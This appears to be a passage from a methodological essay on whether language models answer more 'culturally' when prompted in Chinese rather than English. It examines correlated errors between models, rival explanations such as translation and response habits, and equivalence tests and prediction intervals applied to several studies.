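Shared mistakes don't prove that models share origins, because unrelated models can choose the same plausible wrong answer, as students do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once, so part of any such correlation comes from the events. The human range may also come from quite different questions.

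The choice of benchmark was also the problem in a dispute about creative writing. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that models form an "Artificial Hivemind". When they asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, the responses seemed to fall into just two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The river appeared in 80.5% of responses, and the rest were spread across many rarer images.

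Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally differ greatly. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these exceeded the original similarity threshold. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some similarity remained. Without comparable human answers, nobody can tell how unusual that similarity is.

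### The effective number of models

The design effect used earlier for related items also works for related models. If k models have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent models a group of nine, drawn from seven model families, was equivalent to. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the human majority. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, the number could not exceed about 2.6, however many models were added. The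 same measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 for panels of human annotators, depending on the data set.

Picking models from different companies didn't solve the problem. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar (0.60). When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the effective number dropped to 1.9.

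These correlations describe how models respond to the same items, so they matter when a researcher repeats a test on a second model. In the earlier example with four items, one model gave a standard error of 0.30 points for the language effect over similar items. Suppose a second model answers the same four items, and its item effects vary just as much. If its item effects are unrelated to the first model's, the standard error drops to 0.21. With a correlation of 0.39 it drops only to 0.25, and with 0.77 only to 0.28. Repeating the GPT tests on ERNIE was therefore a weaker check on the choice of items than it looks, and testing new items would have been a better check.

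Similarity between models isn't always a problem for premise 3. If every model reacted to Chinese in the same way, testing one would be enough. Similarity is a problem when the tested models resemble each other more than they resemble the models the claim is about, as with two versions from one company. The premise depends on how much language effects differ from model to model. Correlated errors are a poor guide to that, because models can share many mistakes and still react differently to a change of language. Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair in Kohli's study, yet in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* they moved in opposite directions when the prompt switched from English to the user's native language, though the two studies may have used different versions.

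### Two studies from August 2026

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) provides data on how much such reactions vary. Won and Hu translated 600 questions about friends, family, relationships and work from an advice forum into 12 languages. Eight models answered in each language and then translated their answers into English. In another condition, the models answered in English after an instruction such as "You are a native Korean speaker". GPT-4o rated how much each answer focused on feelings and relationships, which Won and Hu call social attunement. In a separate task, the models chose whether the user should confront the other person, withdraw or try a less direct approach.

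The first two columns of figures show how much social attunement differed from that in ordinary English answers, in standard units. The last column shows how much more often the model chose confrontation when working in English as a "native speaker" than when working in the other language, calculated from the rates Won and Hu report.

| Model | Social attunement: answers in the other language | Social attunement: "native speaker" in English | Extra confrontation as "native speaker" (percentage points) |
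|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.14 | −0.10 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | −0.26 | −0.89 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −0.26 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −0.44 | −0.64 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.38 | −0.88 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.40 | −0.66 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | −0.80 | −1.15 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.09 | −0.14 | 1.2 |
| Average | −0.38 | −0.59 | 3.5 |

Seven of the eight models gave less attuned answers in the other languages. If the models are a random sample, the 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.62 to −0.14, so this result would probably extend to similar models. The cause is less clear, because a model that translates its answers stiffly would also get low scores.

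A study of only two of these eight models could have been badly misleading. Seven of the 28 possible pairs include the one model with a positive effect, so the two effects would not have shared a direction. By the rounded figures in the table, only four pairs would have given a significant average. Three of those pairs consist of two models from the same family, Gemma. The fourth, GPT-5.5 with Qwen 3.6 27B, would have given an average of −0.76, twice the average for all eight models.

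The confrontation result is less certain. On average, the "native speakers" chose confrontation 3.5 points more often, and Won and Hu found the difference significant with a test that counted individual responses. When the models are the sample instead, the interval runs from just below zero to 7 points. Claude alone accounts for 40% of the average difference, and two of the three Gemma models show a slight difference in the opposite direction.

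The two Qwen 3.6 models have the largest gap in the first column, even though they share a developer and generation. A researcher who picked one model per company to avoid duplicates could have reported either a large drop or a small rise for Qwen, depending on which one they picked.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, also found that results depended on the model, although they varied the country in the prompt instead of the language. They asked ten models how someone from each of ten countries would answer 146 questions from the World Values Survey, using six versions of the prompt. They analysed the answers with cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method that infers a group's shared answers from how much its members agree and scores each member by how closely their answers match the shared ones.

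No model was the best match in every domain. Qwen2.5vl 72B scored high on economic values, ethical values and security, while GPT-OSS 120B was closest to the consensus on corruption and religion. Llama 3 70B had the lowest score in several domains. Larger models generally agreed more strongly across prompts than smaller ones. Pothugunta and Lalor conclude that the subject of the questions affected the results more than the choice of model, but a researcher who had tested only Llama 3 70B would have thought much less of how well models match these countries.

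Many of the models in the same study are related. Five of the ten are versions of Qwen and two are versions of Llama 3. Pothugunta and Lalor treated each combination of model and prompt as a separate respondent, so 30 of their 60 respondents were Qwen. They interpret strong agreement among the models as a sign that AI flattens human diversity. Some of that agreement would arise because so many respondents were related models, or the same model with a slightly different prompt. This can't explain all of the results, since the models agreed much less than people did on questions about happiness and well-being in the five less ethnically diverse countries.

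### New versions of the same model

A claim about GPT alone still covers several systems, because OpenAI keeps replacing them, and these systems can differ widely. In Won and Hu's table, the drop in social attunement was nearly three times as large in GPT-5.5 as in GPT-4o when the models answered in other languages, but less than a third as large when they answered in English as a "native speaker". A researcher who had tested only GPT-4o could not have predicted either result for GPT-5.5.

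*From Prompts to Constructs* observes that evidence about a model's reliability stops applying when a new version is released. Some traits do persist, however. In one study it describes, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave stable answers to a personality questionnaire for about four months and across two versions. Developers can update a model without announcing it, and if this happens between the English and Chinese halves of a study, any resulting change in the answers will look like a language effect. Researchers can avoid this by alternating the languages and by requesting a dated version, as Lu and colleagues did with gpt-4-1106-preview.

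Tying a result to a dated model version makes it more precise but also narrower. In 2025, the year the study came out, Sun and Wang were already testing GPT-4.1. Anyone who defends a two-model study by pointing to the number of users therefore has to show that the effect still appears in the version those users have now. Tests of successive GPT versions could support a claim about GPT models over time, but they would add little to a claim about other companies' models.

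## Whether a difference between prompt languages is a difference between cultures

Tests on models are better experiments than tests on people in one respect, because a researcher can randomly choose whether a model gets a question in English or Chinese but cannot randomly assign a person's culture. If a model consistently answers an item differently in the two languages, something about the change of prompt caused the difference.

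Premise 4 is that the difference between prompt languages is due to culture. Translating an English prompt into Chinese changes its words, its script and the kinds of training text it resembles, all at once. Lu and Zhang think the likely cause is the cultural patterns in the training text. Data from a study in two languages fit that explanation, but they also fit several others.

### Two languages and two models

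Testing a model in English and Chinese gives only one comparison between languages, however many answers a researcher collects. If the researcher ranks the two languages by how collectivist their speakers are, the model's scores will either match the ranking or reverse it, and they would match it half the time by chance. The scores could match a ranking by amount of training text or average word length equally well.

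A comparison of one Chinese model with one American model has the same weakness. The companies behind GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 chose their own training text, model sizes and tuning methods, and they work under different regulations. Any of these could explain a difference between the two models. Adding models helps only if the researcher can match them on these features or vary the features independently of country.

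Hu and colleagues tested American and Chinese models, each in two languages, on eight tasks. Four tasks concerned cognitive style and four concerned emotion, where earlier research had found that Americans value excitement more and East Asians value calm more. The difference between the American and Chinese models matched the human pattern on seven of 18 measures, contradicted it on nine and was absent on two. For example, GPT-4o scored higher than ERNIE for relational word pairs (8.10 against 6.04), although East Asians are supposed to prefer these. The American image generator, DALL-E 3, also drew landscapes with more objects than the Chinese one, iRAG-1.0 (11.53 against 8.10), which is another East Asian tendency. Because the landscapes came from separate image generators, the results for each model origin came from two systems.

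The effect of prompt language matched the human pattern on eight measures, contradicted it on seven and was absent on three. One of the eight counts as a match only because neither people nor prompts showed a difference. Many of the measures come from the same task, so they aren't 18 independent tests, but a strong cultural cause should still have produced more matches.

### The same problem in research on people

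Cross-cultural psychologists faced this problem before language models existed. Donald Campbell pointed out in 1961 that comparing two cultures produces uninterpretable data, as Segall, Lonner and Berry (1998) recount in *Cross-Cultural Psychology as a Scholarly Discipline*.

Leung and van de Vijver (2008), in *Strategies for Strengthening Causal Inferences in Cross Cultural Research*, explain why such contrasts are hard to interpret. To show that one thing causes another, a researcher must show that the cause came first, that the two are related, and that no other plausible explanation exists. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because people from two countries differ in many ways. They borrow Campbell's word "molar" for a treatment with many parts, and suggest that culture is probably the most molar treatment imaginable. Changing the prompt language is also a molar treatment,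 even though a researcher can assign the language at random.

In one study of parents and schoolchildren, education could explain what looks like a difference in cultural values between countries. Authoritarian parenting went with better school results in Hong Kong and with worse results in Australia and the United States. But the Hong Kong parents had much less education on average, and among less educated Australian and American parents, authoritarian parenting also went with better results.

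Leung and van de Vijver recommend "unpackaging" culture, which means explaining a difference by a specific element of culture that a study could rule out as the cause. For a language model, that element might be how often Chinese text explains people's behaviour by their circumstances. A researcher could count such explanations in the training text of several open models, then check whether models trained on more of them show larger language effects on attribution tasks.

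Testing more cultures also helps, though related cultures help less. In 1889 the scientist Francis Galton objected that tribes with the same custom might all have got it from one source, and so would not be separate evidence. Claessens and colleagues reviewed the 100 most cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for such links, which produce more false positives. *Non-Independence of Nations*, a later paper, treats the problem as a special case of confounding, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the result, and warns against using one standard remedy in every study.

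A researcher who adds Japanese and Korean to Chinese therefore gains fewer than two independent cases, because the three societies have exchanged writing, religion and philosophy for centuries. If the effects of ten languages correlated at 0.5, the languages would count as only about 1.8 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of models, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8. The languages inside a model are also related because the same model learned all of them. Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that models represent a concept in largely the same way in every language, in a shared space centred on English.

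### Rival explanations of a language effect

The table lists five reasons answers could differ between prompt languages even if Chinese prompts don't draw out a Chinese way of thinking. For each reason, it gives a test that could distinguish it from a cultural explanation.

| Explanation | How it could produce a language effect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The Chinese item asks something slightly different | Use several independent translations, and some items first written in Chinese |
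| Response habits | The model agrees more, or chooses the middle more, in one language | Add reversed statements and control items with no cultural content |
| Tokenisation | The model splits the two texts into fragments in different ways | Feed an open model the same Chinese sentence split in several ways |
| Topics in the training text | Text about a subject comes from different kinds of sources in each language | Vary the subjects of the items and compare the sources in open training data |
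| Explicit cues | A name, place or nationality appears in only one version | Put each cue into both languages |

The topics are the hardest to separate from culture, because what people write about is partly cultural. If Chinese text about families deals more with caring for elderly parents than English text does, a model that mentions parents more often in Chinese may reflect a real difference between societies. But a developer's Chinese data might contain many official notices, and its English data many forum posts. A model could then sound more dutiful in Chinese even if Chinese and American forum users think alike.

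None of the four studies discussed below tested tokenisation or topics. They have more to say about translation, response habits and explicit cues.

### How much a translation can change

Tian's audit of seven open models, *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, found its largest language effect on a trait with a doubtful translation. In English, the models rated humans 2.6 points above AI for emotional perceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. In Chinese, where the phrase means something closer to "considerate", the difference was almost zero. For productivity, the other trait whose meaning shifted in translation, the models rated AI 1.1 points above humans in English and 0.4 in Chinese.

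Tian found these shifts through blind back-translation. Two models from outside the study translated the Chinese items into English and the English terms into Chinese, without seeing the other version, and Tian, a native Chinese speaker, judged whether the meanings matched. This check is sensible, but it passed *rénlèi* as a translation of "a human", although the Chinese word can also mean humankind. When Tian replaced it with *yí gè rén*, "a person", the Chinese rating of human creativity fell by 1.47 points, and the human lead over AI shrank from about 1.7 points to 0.2.

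So a noun that had passed the check had a larger effect than many published language effects. This also weakens the audit's best case for a real difference, which is intrinsic worth. Humans scored higher than AI on that trait by 2.7 points in English and 1.6 in Chinese. The wording for the trait had passed the check, but *rénlèi* had passed it too. Tian concludes that the data support no cultural interpretation.

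Rewording items within one language shows how much results vary without a change of language. In Tian's data, the differences between human and AI ratings correlated at 0.53 on average between templates, each covering both English and Chinese, and at 0.56 between the two languages. Each language's result averages four templates, so it should be more stable than a single template's result. If changing the language had the same effect as changing the wording, a rough calculation gives an expected correlation of about 0.7 between the languages. Language therefore probably added some variation, though much of the variation would have occurred without it.

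### Agreement, middle answers and high ratings

People in different groups use rating scales differently. Leung and van de Vijver cite a study in which Hispanic Americans chose extreme answers more often than White Americans. They point out that adding a constant to every answer from one group would create a large cultural difference without changing the correlations between items. A questionnaire can therefore have the same structure in English and Chinese and still give misleading averages.

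Tian's models used the scale differently in the two languages. They rated six things on each trait, including a human, a dog, a calculator and a corporation. When they rated each thing in a separate prompt, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.52 points in English and 0.82 in Chinese. The calculator scored 1.27 for emotional perceptiveness in English but 4.00, the midpoint of the scale, in Chinese. It's hard to see a cultural reason for that. When the models rated all six things in one Chinese prompt, the calculator's score dropped to 2.33.

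If a model's ratings span a narrower range in one language than in another, the difference can look like a change of opinion. Suppose a model's Chinese ratings lie only 54% as far from the midpoint of 4 as its English ones, which is the ratio of Tian's two standard deviations. A collectivist statement that the model rates 2 in English then gets 4 − 0.54 × 2 ≈ 2.9 in Chinese, so the model looks 0.9 points more collectivist in Chinese. A statement that it rates 6 in English gets about 5.1, so it looks 0.9 points less collectivist. The direction of the language effect therefore depends on whether the model agrees or disagrees with the statement.

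Reversed statements expose a tendency to agree, and Hu and colleagues' study allows a similar check. They asked models to imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally feel various emotions, on a scale that went up to 5. English prompts raised the ratings for both excited states (from 4.12 to 4.52) and calm ones (from 4.72 to 4.93). If the prompts had drawn out American preferences, they should have raised the ratings for excited states and lowered those for calm ones.

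A general tendency to give higher ratings in English would produce the average of these two increases, about 0.3 points. The excited states rose by 0.2 points more than the calm ones, which fits the cultural account, but the calm states had little room to rise. ERNIE gave them the maximum of 5 in every English run, so the scale's upper limit may explain some or all of the 0.2-point difference.

Free answers showed the same pattern. When the models described their "ideal state", they used more words in English for both excitement (1.50 against 0.44) and calm (2.83 against 1.90). Hu and colleagues attribute this to emotional verbosity in English. Dividing the counts by the length of each answer would have been a simple check.

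### Names, nationalities and judges

Hu and colleagues found their clearest support for the cultural account in the attribution task, but the English and Chinese versions of its story differ in more than language. The English version is about a coworker called "Z" at a company. The Chinese version is about "Xiao Li", a typically Chinese name, and introduces him as a member of the group. It also calls the workplace a *dānwèi*, a word for an employer that many people in China associate with state institutions. A reader of the Chinese version therefore knows the story has a Chinese setting and reads about the group just before judging whether the group was to blame.

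These cues may not have mattered much, since GPT-4o was given the same Chinese story and only ERNIE's ratings of individual causes changed significantly. Testing whether the language or the cues changed ERNIE's ratings would require using Xiao Li in the English version and Z in the Chinese one.

The scoring can also introduce a language effect. Hu and colleagues used other AI models to count the objects in the landscapes, and gave these judges Chinese instructions for pictures from Chinese prompts and English instructions for the rest. Chinese prompts led to 10.71 extra objects on average and English ones to 8.91. Part of that difference could come from how the judges count in each language. Having every judge score every picture in both languages would show whether it does.

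### Prompt language against a stated country

A more direct approach is to state the user's culture in the prompt and vary the language separately. If Chinese prompts change the answers by evoking Chinese culture, they should move them in the same direction as a sentence that says the user is Chinese.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* asked three models to advise users from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts were in English or the user's language, and either named no country or included a sentence such as "I am from China". Two AI judges scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

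When both versions of the prompt stated the user's country, switching from English to the user's language moved Claude's advice by −0.144 points, towards collectivism, and Gemini's by +0.139, away from it. GPT-5.4's shift of +0.094 was not significant. The average of the three shifts is only 0.03. For China, the average score across the three models was 3.50 in both languages, although opposite shifts in different models could have cancelled out. Adding "I am from China" to the Chinese prompt had a much larger effect, lowering the score from 3.95 to 3.50.

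Because the audit covers several languages, it can test the prediction that languages from more collectivist societies push the advice further towards collectivism, which English and Chinese alone can't do. But with the country stated, switching from English to German lowered the score by 0.25, while switching to Portuguese for Brazilian users raised it by 0.25, even though Brazil is more collectivist than Germany in the survey the audit used. Across all eight languages other than English, the correlation between the shift and the country's own score is about 0.2, which is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance with so few languages.

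Stating the country in the prompt could also hide an effect of language, as Sun and Wang's "average Chinese person" instruction may have done. The prompts that don't state a country avoid this problem. Answers to the Chinese ones scored 3.95 and answers to the English ones 4.23, a difference of 0.28 towards collectivism. However, the judges' instructions included the user's country, and the English baseline covered only the United States. The judges therefore scored the English answers as advice to an American and the Chinese answers as advice to someone from China, which may account for part of the difference.

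Google Translate produced the audit's prompts, and nobody checked them by translating them back. The paper names formality as a rival explanation, because formal Hindi, for example, is more deferential than casual English. It correctly argues that formality can't explain the large effects of naming a country in an English prompt, but formality could still explain the effects of language.

In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models read a message from a friend showing signs of mild depression. The study crossed the two languages with an instruction to answer like someone from China or from the United States. Its results for DeepSeek-V3 are the best evidence for premise 4 in these four studies. The next table gives the average likelihood, from 0 to 100, that DeepSeek would recommend a therapist, calculated from the averages and differences in the paper.

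| Prompt language | Background: China | Background: United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36 | 56 |
| English | 67 | 73 |

The Chinese language and the Chinese background each lowered the recommendation, and it was lowest when the two were combined. One would expect this if both evoked a society where seeking help carries more stigma. Two bilingual speakers had checked the translation.

But DeepSeek also rated how depressed the friend was, and in Chinese it answered exactly 40 in all 200 runs, while in English the average was 62.87. A model that rates a friend as less depressed has less reason to suggest a therapist, whatever it associates with therapy. This can't explain the 20-point gap between the two backgrounds in Chinese, because the depression rating was 40 for both, but it might explain the gap between the languages. And if DeepSeek merely tends to answer "40" to questions of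 this kind in Chinese, a response habit explains that gap.

A Chinese background raised the depression rating in GPT-4o but lowered it by about one point in DeepSeek's English answers. Even an explicit reference to China doesn't shift the rating in the same direction in every model, which makes it harder to say in advance what a "Chinese" answer would be. The study also uses only one message from one friend. The difference between prompt languages could still harm users, because someone who writes in Chinese may get weaker encouragement to seek help whether or not culture is the cause.

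Every prompt in that study named a background, so the study can't isolate the effect of language. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) tested prompts in English and simplified Chinese, each with an American cultural instruction, with a Chinese one and with none.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) used English and Arabic, and varied the language of the text describing the respondent separately from the language of the question. If the question stays in English and only the text around it is in Arabic, a shift in the answers can't come from a mistranslated question. The study also asked a system called JEV the questions without describing any respondent. In 15 of 16 combinations of set-up and language, JEV's answers were closer to those it gave as an American than to those it gave as a Saudi. The exception was an Arabic prompt in the third person, which produced answers about midway between the two.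 Arabic alone was therefore rarely enough to make the answers more Saudi than American.

### The comparison with bilingual people

Defenders of the cultural account can reply that bilingual people also give different answers in different languages, and that few psychologists dismiss this as an artefact. The mental-health study builds on an experiment by Heller and colleagues, in which Chinese–English bilinguals had more positive attitudes towards mental health issues when they read the same scenario in English.

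The parallel makes it plausible that a language can act as a cue. The same person, with the same memories and education, can respond differently in Chinese and in English, so a language effect within one model isn't suspicious in itself. The effect also doesn't have to appear on every task.

If a model's answers differ between prompt languages in the same way as bilingual people's answers, that doesn't show that the cause is the same, because a model hasn't lived among the speakers of either language. The human results also have more than one possible explanation. The mental-health study cites research on the foreign-language effect, in which thinking in a foreign language makes some decisions less biased. A person's English answers may differ from their Chinese ones partly because English is the foreign language. It's unclear what would count as a foreign language for a model.

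Using word triads, Ji and colleagues found a language effect in students in Beijing but not in students who had learned English early. A model learns both languages during the same training, so it resembles the early learners more than the students in Beijing. If so, the human results suggest that models should show little or no language effect on triads, yet GPT-4o and ERNIE both showed one, in opposite directions.

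If people and models answered the same translated items, a close match between them would not show that a difference between prompt languages is cultural, because a translation that changed an item's meaning would shift bilingual people's ratings as well as the models'. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reduced this problem by using moral dilemmas that people had judged independently in each language. It found that the moral values in a scenario predicted the models' judgments very differently depending on the language, but that these differences only partly matched known patterns in human cultures.

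With people, researchers can hold the language constant and vary the culture, for instance by giving Chinese and American students the same test in English. The closest equivalent for models would be to train two small models on the same English text but different Chinese text. The first would get text written in Chinese by Chinese authors, and the second a Chinese translation of text by American authors on the same topics. Both would answer the same Chinese and English items. If only the first gave more collectivist answers in Chinese than in English, translation of the items, tokenisation and the script could not explain the difference, because they would be the same for both models. If both did, the cause would probably not be the outlook of Chinese writers.

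## What a study that finds no average effect can show

The language effects in Sun and Wang's study were close to zero when averaged over eight models. That can happen because language hardly affects any model, because it raises some models' scores and lowers others', or because the study is too small to detect an effect that exists. Readers can't tell from a p-value which of these explanations is correct.

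### Why p > 0.05 does not mean "no effect"

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data would not be surprising if the true difference were zero, but they might be just as unsurprising if it were half a point. Psychologists often forget this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

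Sun and Wang likewise report "No language effect" for their syllogisms. Their regression coefficient for language was 0.0235 with a p-value of 0.914, which implies a standard error of about 0.22. The models got about 37% of the items right overall. If that were the accuracy in one language, the 95% interval for accuracy in the other would run from 28% to 48%. An analysis that compared the same item in both languages might give a narrower range than the published p-value does.

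An equivalence test is a better tool for this purpose. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests, one against each bound:

t (lower) = (estimate + bound) / standard error

t (upper) = (estimate − bound) / standard error

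If both one-sided tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that any effect lies between the bounds. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between them. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test excludes 5% at one end.

In an example from the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, researchers tire people out by having them carry heavy boxes and want to show that this doesn't affect their mood. With 15 people in each group, the tired group's mood is 0.32 points lower, with a p-value of 0.42 and a 90% interval from −0.99 to 0.35. If a difference of half a point matters, the study is inconclusive, although many researchers would report that mood did not differ. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the interval would run from −0.50 to −0.14, just inside the half-point bounds, so the difference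 would be statistically significant but too small to matter.

### Choosing the smallest effect of interest on a seven-point scale

Medical researchers have a rule of thumb for seven-point scales. Guyatt, Juniper and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting treatment effects in randomised trials*, report that the smallest difference patients consider important is often about 0.5 points per question. A difference of about 1 point is moderate and one above 1.5 is large. The rule comes from people with conditions such as asthma rating their own symptoms, so for a language model half a point is only a convention.

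A bound based on human cultural differences would be easier to defend. If Chinese and American respondents differed by 0.8 points on the same items, a researcher might require a model's language effect to be at least half that large to count as a cultural tendency. Setting this bound requires human answers to the same items.

For replications, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes the "small telescopes" approach, which the psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed in 2015. It sets the bound at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If a larger study rules out effects of that size, the original study had too little power to reliably detect any smaller effect that might exist.

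The original GPT and ERNIE study used 12 items for attribution, which gives 33% power to detect an effect of about 0.48 standard deviations of the item effects. The t-values in Sun and Wang's attribution experiment imply that the language effect varies between statements with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points. The bound is therefore about 0.3 points. Basing the bound on the original 100 runs per language would make no sense, because the runs hardly vary at temperature 0 and the bound could shrink to almost nothing.

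Researchers should choose the bound before they see the data, since afterwards it's easy to pick one that gives the preferred answer. Nobody chose one in advance here, so it is safer to try both 0.3 and 0.5.

### The average effect and the effect in a new model

In the attribution experiment, the eight language effects ranged from −0.183 points (GPT) to 0.567 (Qwen). Their mean is 0.023 and their standard deviation is 0.234, so the standard error of the mean is 0.234 / √8 ≈ 0.083. With 7 degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval is

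0.023 ± 2.36 × 0.083 ≈ −0.17 to 0.22

The 90% interval, from −0.13 to 0.18, lies within ±0.2. If the scoring is sound, Sun and Wang could therefore have concluded that the average effect in models like these is probably smaller than 0.2 points, which is a stronger claim than that it was not significant.

The paper's p-value for the average, 0.24, implies a standard error of about 0.02, a quarter of the figure above. It seems to come from pooling all 960 pairs of ratings as if they were independent, which treats the eight models as a fixed factor. Both calculations give a non-significant result here, but if the average had been slightly larger, the pooled one would have given a significant effect that might not extend to other models.

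A confidence interval for the mean shows how precisely a study has estimated the average. As *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* stresses, it says nothing about how much the individual effects vary. For that, a researcher needs a prediction interval, the range in which the effect for a new, untested model is expected to fall:

mean ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

For attribution, the prediction interval is 0.023 ± 2.36 × 0.234 × 1.06, or about −0.56 to 0.61. The average is near zero, but the next model could plausibly differ by half a point in either direction. Testing more models would narrow the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval can't become narrower than the real variation between models.

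The table gives the same calculation for the three experiments with ratings.

| Experiment | Mean language effect | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: change (0 to 1) | 0.005 | −0.004 to 0.015 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| 2: attribution (1 to 7) | 0.023 | −0.17 to 0.22 | −0.56 to 0.61 |
| 4: relationships (1 to 7) | −0.004 | −0.16 to 0.15 | −0.47 to 0.46 |

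Experiment 1 is the clearest null result. Rescaled to seven points, its prediction interval would run only from about −0.14 to 0.21. Language made very little difference to any of these models' estimates of how likely a situation was to improve, although that task had little to do with collectivism.

Some of the spread between models is noise from the choice of items. In the attribution experiment, if the ratings are independent, this noise accounts for about 5% of the variance between models, so nearly all of the spread reflects real differences between them. In Experiment 4, which had only one rating per scenario, the noise accounts for about a third of the variance. Removing it narrows the prediction interval for Experiment 4 to roughly ±0.39.

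These intervals are rough. *Random effects meta-analysis*, a study of how well such intervals perform, recommends reporting both kinds but advises caution when there are few studies and their results vary widely. The same caution applies to eight models, for which the true standard deviation for attribution could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.48. The formula also assumes a bell-shaped distribution, but seven of the effects are within 0.2 points of zero and the eighth, Qwen's, is far above them and accounts for much of the interval's width.

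Similarly, Guyatt and colleagues point out that a medical treatment can have an important effect on many patients even if its average benefit is well below the smallest benefit that matters. The average over eight models has little relevance for someone who uses Qwen in Chinese.

### Seven significant results in 24 tests

Seven of the 24 language effects in the three rating experiments were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance. If language never mattered and the tests were independent, seven or more would be significant in only about one in 8,000 sets of tests. The real odds are less extreme because all eight models answered the same items, but chance is still unlikely to explain all seven.

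Chance could easily explain one or two of the seven significant results. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 24 ≈ 0.002. Only the attribution results for Qwen and GPT meet that threshold. Five of the seven remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a milder correction designed to keep false positives to 5% of the significant results.

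Sun and Wang also appear to have treated the four ratings for each attribution story as independent. If the language effects within a story correlate above about 0.4, ERNIE's result is no longer significant even at the ordinary threshold. GPT's result also loses significance if the correlation is above about 0.67. Qwen's result would remain significant even if all four language effects in each story were identical.

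Five of the eight models (DeepSeek, ERNIE, GPT, Kimi and Qwen) had at least one significant language effect, but Sun and Wang write that "75% of tested models are largely language-agnostic". The 75% figure fits Experiments 1 and 4 separately, since six models showed no significant effect in each. However, the six models differed between those experiments, and only three models (37.5%) had no significant effect in any of the three experiments. With three tests per model, about one of the eight models would have a significant result by chance alone.

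The claim could still be true because of the word "largely", since a model with one tiny effect might count as language-agnostic. Equivalence tests check whether each effect is smaller than a chosen bound. With a bound of 0.5 points, and Experiment 1 rescaled to a seven-point scale, seven of the eight models pass in all three experiments and only Qwen fails, on attribution. Grok's standard error can't be recovered for two of the experiments, but it would have to be nearly five times as large as any other model's for Grok to fail. With a bound of 0.3, only Claude, DeepSeek and ERNIE pass in all three. Some of the failures are inconclusive. For example, Gemini's effect in Experiment 4 has a 90% interval from about 0.01 to 0.46, which includes values on both sides of the bound.

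The share of language-agnostic models is 88% or 38%, depending on whether a difference of 0.3 points matters. Sun and Wang's data support the claim that large effects of language were rare in these tasks. Only Qwen's language effect on attribution, with a d of 0.54, reaches medium size by the usual labels, whereas Lu and Zhang described their effects to Dolan as medium to large. The two studies may have calculated d differently, though.

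The best evidence against a shared cultural tendency is that the 24 effects have no consistent direction, with 11 positive, 11 negative and two zero. GPT's ratings were significantly lower in Chinese on attribution and significantly higher on relationships. A shared tendency would look more like the overall result in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, where all seven models favoured humans over AI in English and five did so in Chinese.

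Prompt language can still change what models say, as *LLMs and Cultural Values* found when it tested ten models with 63 survey items in 11 languages. But these changes need not move models in general towards the outlook of the people who speak the language. The eight-model results count against the claim that models in general become more holistic in Chinese, but they don't rule out that some do.

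### What the attribution average measures

That conclusion depends partly on reversing the ratings of either the statements about character (dispositional) or those about circumstances (situational) before averaging all the ratings, a step Sun and Wang don't describe. They mention analysing the two kinds of attribution separately, but their results give only one combined figure for each model.

If the dispositional ratings were not reversed before averaging, the average could hide a large effect. GPT's t-value implies that its 120 differences between Chinese and English ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.56 points, or a variance of 0.32. Suppose that Chinese prompts raised the situational ratings by 0.4 points and lowered the same number of dispositional ratings by 0.4. The average would not change, but the two shifts would account for half of the observed variance (0.16 of 0.32).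 So neither the published figures nor the equivalence test on the average can rule out shifts of this size in GPT.

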